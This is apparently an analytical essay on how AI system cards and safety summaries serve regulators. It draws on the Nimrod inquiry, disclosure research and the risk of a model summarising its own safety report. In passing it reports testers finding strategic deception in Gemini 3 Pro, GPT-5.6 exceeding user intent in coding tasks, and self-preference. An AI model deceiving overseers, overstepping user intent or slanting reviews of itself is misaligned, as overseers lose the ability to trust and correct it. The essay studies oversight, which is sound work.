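System cards have grown quickly. Workroom Productions (2026) counted six pages of assessment in the June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 pages in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. But outsiders have complained about too little information as well as too much. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had still not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already in use, despite promising governments to be open about its risk assessments.

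Some expert readers want long reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who analyses system cards closely, found OpenAI's shorter card for GPT-5.5 "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's (thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*). He called the GPT-5.6 card a light read that lacks a lot of what Anthropic includes (thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*). He is an unusual reader, but auditors would probably agree with him, because they can't check a result from a one-line verdict.

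Google DeepMind's 25-page report on Gemini 3 Pro shows that a short document can give clear verdicts but leave out details an overseer may need. For each dangerous capability, the company says in a word whether the model reached the threshold. For misalignment, the answer is no. Two pages later, the company mentions that outside testers found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". It judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough. That may be correct, but an overseer who reads only the verdicts will miss the testers' finding, which she might weigh differently, and one who reads the whole report will learn little about the circumstances of the deception.

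### What the first pages tell a busy reader

Most busy readers will rely on the developer's own summary, which can work well when it is candid. In July 2026 Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gave the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low" on the first page of the summary, because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made Anthropic less certain. Someone who read only the summary, four pages out of 210, would have seen the change.

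OpenAI begins its GPT-5.6 card with the six most important things to know. The first is that the models are better at cybersecurity tasks but don't reach the company's highest risk level. The third sentence of that point reports a separate finding, that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what the user intended, although it still rarely did so. A hospital that planned to let the model act unsupervised would want that finding listed separately. The sixth point is mainly an argument for giving many people access to the models. So a developer's summary may be accurate and still reflect what the developer wants to emphasise.

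### How overseers differ from consumers

Most of the evidence on disclosure comes from consumers, patients and borrowers, and overseers differ from them in ways that partly cancel out.

| | Consumer | AI overseer | Better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Usually none | Often technical or legal | Overseer |
| Time | Unpaid minutes | Paid hours or days | Overseer |
| Questions | Companies can ignore them | The law may compel an answer | Overseer |
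| Response to bad news | Go elsewhere | Refuse approval, impose a fine or stop the system, where the law allows | Overseer |
| Subject of the text | Often familiar, such as a loan | New kinds of test and risk | Consumer |
| What the discloser knows | More than the reader | Far more, because it built the model and designed many of the tests | Consumer |
| Pace | One contract may last for years | A new model every few weeks | Consumer |
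| Who pays for a mistake | Mainly the reader | Mainly other people | Consumer |

Given the first two rows, we can learn almost nothing about overseers from the click logs. A paid official will open the card. Failures are more likely when the official has to understand a result and weigh it.

Professional investors are a closer comparison, and it is worrying that even they overlooked important changes of wording in annual reports. But investors follow thousands of companies, while only about ten developers account for all the models in Free Systems' tool, so an AI regulator can study each developer much more closely.

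The power to punish can also make reports longer, because a developer that fears a fine for leaving something out has the same reason to add another paragraph as any company's lawyers.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, an old patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. The case is the closest precedent for AI oversight because the people who received the key safety document were professionals with the authority to reject it.

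That document was a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared it for the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft. BAE's engineers had to list the hazards, estimate how likely and how serious each was, and explain what kept the risk acceptable. Another defence company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser.

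Haddon-Cave concluded that leaking or overflowing fuel had probably touched a very hot air pipe in a bay near one of the tanks. The safety case, which he called "a lamentable job from start to finish", covered that part of the aircraft but wrongly treated a fuel leak there as improbable. When BAE handed over its work, more than 40% of the hazards were still "open" and about 30% were unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not tell the ministry's team how many remained open. QinetiQ's staff supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports, and the ministry's team accepted the work. Almost everyone assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

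He also criticised military safety cases in general as too long, repetitive and full of impenetrable detail. He thought some of the bulk was there to justify an invoice or give the report a "thud factor". He recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of arguing that a system was safe. He wanted them to be succinct and easy to understand, with more input from the people who operate the equipment.

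A shorter safety case might not have saved the aircraft. Ten pages could have contained the same wrong estimate, and QinetiQ might not have read them either. The ministry most needed one number, the share of hazards still open, and somebody to ask for it. The episode strongly supports Haddon-Cave's point that an argument for safety is a poor tool for finding danger.

The Nimrod disaster is a single case, so it can't show how often expert review fails, and its investigators could tell in hindsight which page mattered. System cards also differ from safety cases because much of a card reports test results without arguing that the model is safe for a particular use. A hospital that wants to use the model has to make that argument itself. Overseers may also have only weeks before the next model, whereas the Nimrod aircraft changed slowly.

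### Three ways a disclosure rule can miss its aim

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines another kind of AI disclosure, the training data summaries that California and the EU require. It argues that policymakers make three mistakes, all of which could also affect rules about system cards.

The first mistake is requiring information that doesn't serve the rule's aim. Suppose the aim is to let people find out whether a developer trained a model on their personal data. California's law requires developers to state whether their datasets include personal information, but an individual can't learn from that whether hers is included. She would need something like a search tool where she could submit a document and find out whether it was in the training data.

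The second is a lack of enforcement. Outsiders often can't check a training-data summary by testing the model, because a model may have learned from a text without ever reproducing it. System cards are easier to check because outside experts can repeat some of the tests once a model is on sale, although they may need special access to test a version without safeguards.

The third mistake is assuming that publication will change what developers do or what the public understands. New Zealand's climate reports became much more complete without consistently changing investors' decisions, and the same could happen with AI reports. Shen and colleagues analyse policies and earlier research instead of measuring effects, so their three gaps are best treated as questions to ask about a rule before passing it.

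### An attempt to make system cards comparable

Overseers often want to know whether one model is riskier than another, which is hard to tell from system cards. Campsie and colleagues found that some developers concentrate on benchmarks and others on safety tests. Even when two developers report the same benchmark, they may have used different tools, a different subset of tasks or a different amount of computation.

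Comparing two cards from the same company can be nearly as hard. OpenAI warns that scores in its latest table are generally not directly comparable with scores outside it, because its graders, policies and test data change. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro more attempts and better tools than earlier models, and says this rules out a strict comparison.

Campsie and colleagues responded by putting the most useful facts about each model on something like a Pokémon card, with a few scores and a short description. The cards are easy to read, and the tool lets people look for gaps in what developers report. But a small card, like a short consent form, has to leave some information out.

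The card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives a score of 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models must work out unfamiliar games. The score alone doesn't show which tools the model had or how much computation it used, so a reader who sets it beside another model's score may be comparing results from different conditions.

*Evaluation Cards*, another recent proposal, would combine the details of the model, the benchmark and the particular test run in one structured record. That would help specialists see when two scores are comparable. To test whether either format helps officials, researchers would need to give some officials the new card and others the original document, then ask both groups the same questions.

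### Letting a machine read the report

An official with 317 pages to read will probably ask a chatbot for a summary. The best argument for doing so comes from finance. *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev) used a GPT model to summarise transcripts of investor calls and the sections of company filings in which managers discuss results. The summaries were much shorter than the originals, and their tone explained the share-price reaction better. Companies with more padding in their documents also tended to have less efficient share prices, which fits the idea that padding hides information from readers.

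This result shows that a machine-written summary can keep the information investors respond to. But a summary that matches their reaction could still omit whatever they overlook. The summaries also exaggerated the tone of the originals, so a summary of a positive document was more positive than the document. An overseer needs a report's qualifications at least as much as its overall tone.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how summaries affect their readers. They showed 278 Americans four products from Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash, and asked how likely they were to buy each one for a friend. Participants first saw only the product's description. Then half saw an AI summary of customer reviews followed by some of the reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. The researchers had rewritten some summaries to reverse their meaning, so a summary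 could contradict the reviews.

Participants' opinions moved in the direction of the summary. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones, and summaries had more effect when participants saw them first. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more, so they seem to have underestimated how much the summaries swayed them.

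Participants in the experiment sided more with the reviews when the summary and the reviews conflicted, and reading the reviews second could overturn a first impression that came from the summary. An official who reads the summary and then the relevant original pages may therefore correct many of the summary's errors. But participants had to read the reviews, whereas a busy official does not have to read the original pages. Participants were also judging a dog leash, which is a very different task from judging a risk assessment.

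### When the summariser resembles the system under review

The chatbot that summarises a system card may be the model the card describes, or a closely related one. Developers already use their models this way. Google DeepMind used Gemini, alongside human inspection, to help sort through records of Gemini 3 Pro's tests. The contents page of Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists a section called "Claude's review of this assessment".

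One danger is that similar models make similar mistakes. Suppose a model that checks test records overlooks 20% of the serious faults, and a second model that reviews its work also overlooks 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

of the faults get past both. If the second model is a copy that overlooks exactly the same ones, 20% get past both, and the second review has added nothing except confidence.

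A model may also favour text or behaviour like its own. Anthropic appears to take this seriously, since it lists a "self-preference evaluation" among the checks on the reliability of its alignment assessment. If a model had aims that its overseers would reject, they would have especially little reason to trust its summary of its own safety report.

In the one contrary case, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with Mowshowitz that Anthropic's reasons for changing a risk threshold were poor, according to his analysis of the model's card (thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*). So a model can criticise its developer, though this one may simply have been agreeing with its user.

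Using another company's model to write the summary would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. Its mistakes still wouldn't be fully independent of the first model's, because developers train their models on much of the same text. A rival's model might also be unfairly harsh. An overseer can check any summariser by giving it old system cards from which experts have already picked out the important findings, and counting how many of those findings appear in the summary.

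### Five practices and the support for each

No experiment has tested any of these practices on AI overseers, so the support for them comes from other fields.

Testing comprehension has the best support. Readers of consent forms felt well informed even when they got a third of the questions wrong, and there is no obvious reason officials would be better at noticing what they have missed. Before an approval, someone other than the developer could ask the official five or six questions, such as whether the company has changed its rating of a risk since the last card, and why. The official would then reread the pages relevant to any wrong answers. There is good evidence that such a test exposes misunderstanding, but much weaker evidence that correcting wrong answers leads to better decisions.

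The evidence for including a list of changes since the last report is fair. *Lazy Prices* showed that professionals miss changes in wording, although nobody has tested whether a list would fix this. The quality of the list would matter a great deal. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 described a narrower definition of one weapons risk as a clarification, when the company's policy called it a revision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 has a dated list of corrections, but it mixes trivial items with important ones. One entry standardises capital letters in footnotes, and another corrects a commitment about "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models", which covers fewer models. A useful list would put changes in risk ratings, thresholds and commitments first and trivial corrections last.

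A document with a stated decision begins with what the overseer has to decide, such as whether a model may order drugs without a pharmacist's approval. The evidence that this helps is moderate but indirect. Payday borrowers responded to a figure that bore on their next decision, whereas credit card customers ignored a general rate. Shen and colleagues make a similar point about rules with vague aims. Without a stated decision, nobody can tell which of 90,000 words are material. A public system card has too many readers to focus on one decision, so each overseer would have to ask for a short separate document.

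The record on independent auditors is mixed. They can examine things that no official could check from the text. But QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows that an adviser who doesn't read the documents can make matters worse, and restaurant inspectors had little to lose by being generous. How auditors choose what to check also matters. Suppose a card contains 200 test results and an auditor repeats 20 chosen at random. If 5% of the results are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. If only the decisive result is wrong, the chance is 10%. An auditor who knows what the overseer has to decide can start with the results that matter most. Auditors should also state what they read and what they repeated, and the developer should not be able to replace them for giving an unwelcome answer.

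There is little direct evidence that giving overseers the power to question developers helps. Consent researchers count longer discussions among the more promising ways to improve understanding, but their studies involved patients. The Nimrod inquiry criticised the failure to ask intelligent questions at the meetings where the ministry accepted BAE's work. People rarely ask about a fact they don't know is missing, so a fixed set of questions would help: which risks remain unresolved, which planned tests the developer did not run, and which result came closest to changing its conclusion. Asking them takes very little effort, and the first might have revealed the Nimrod's open hazards before anyone signed.
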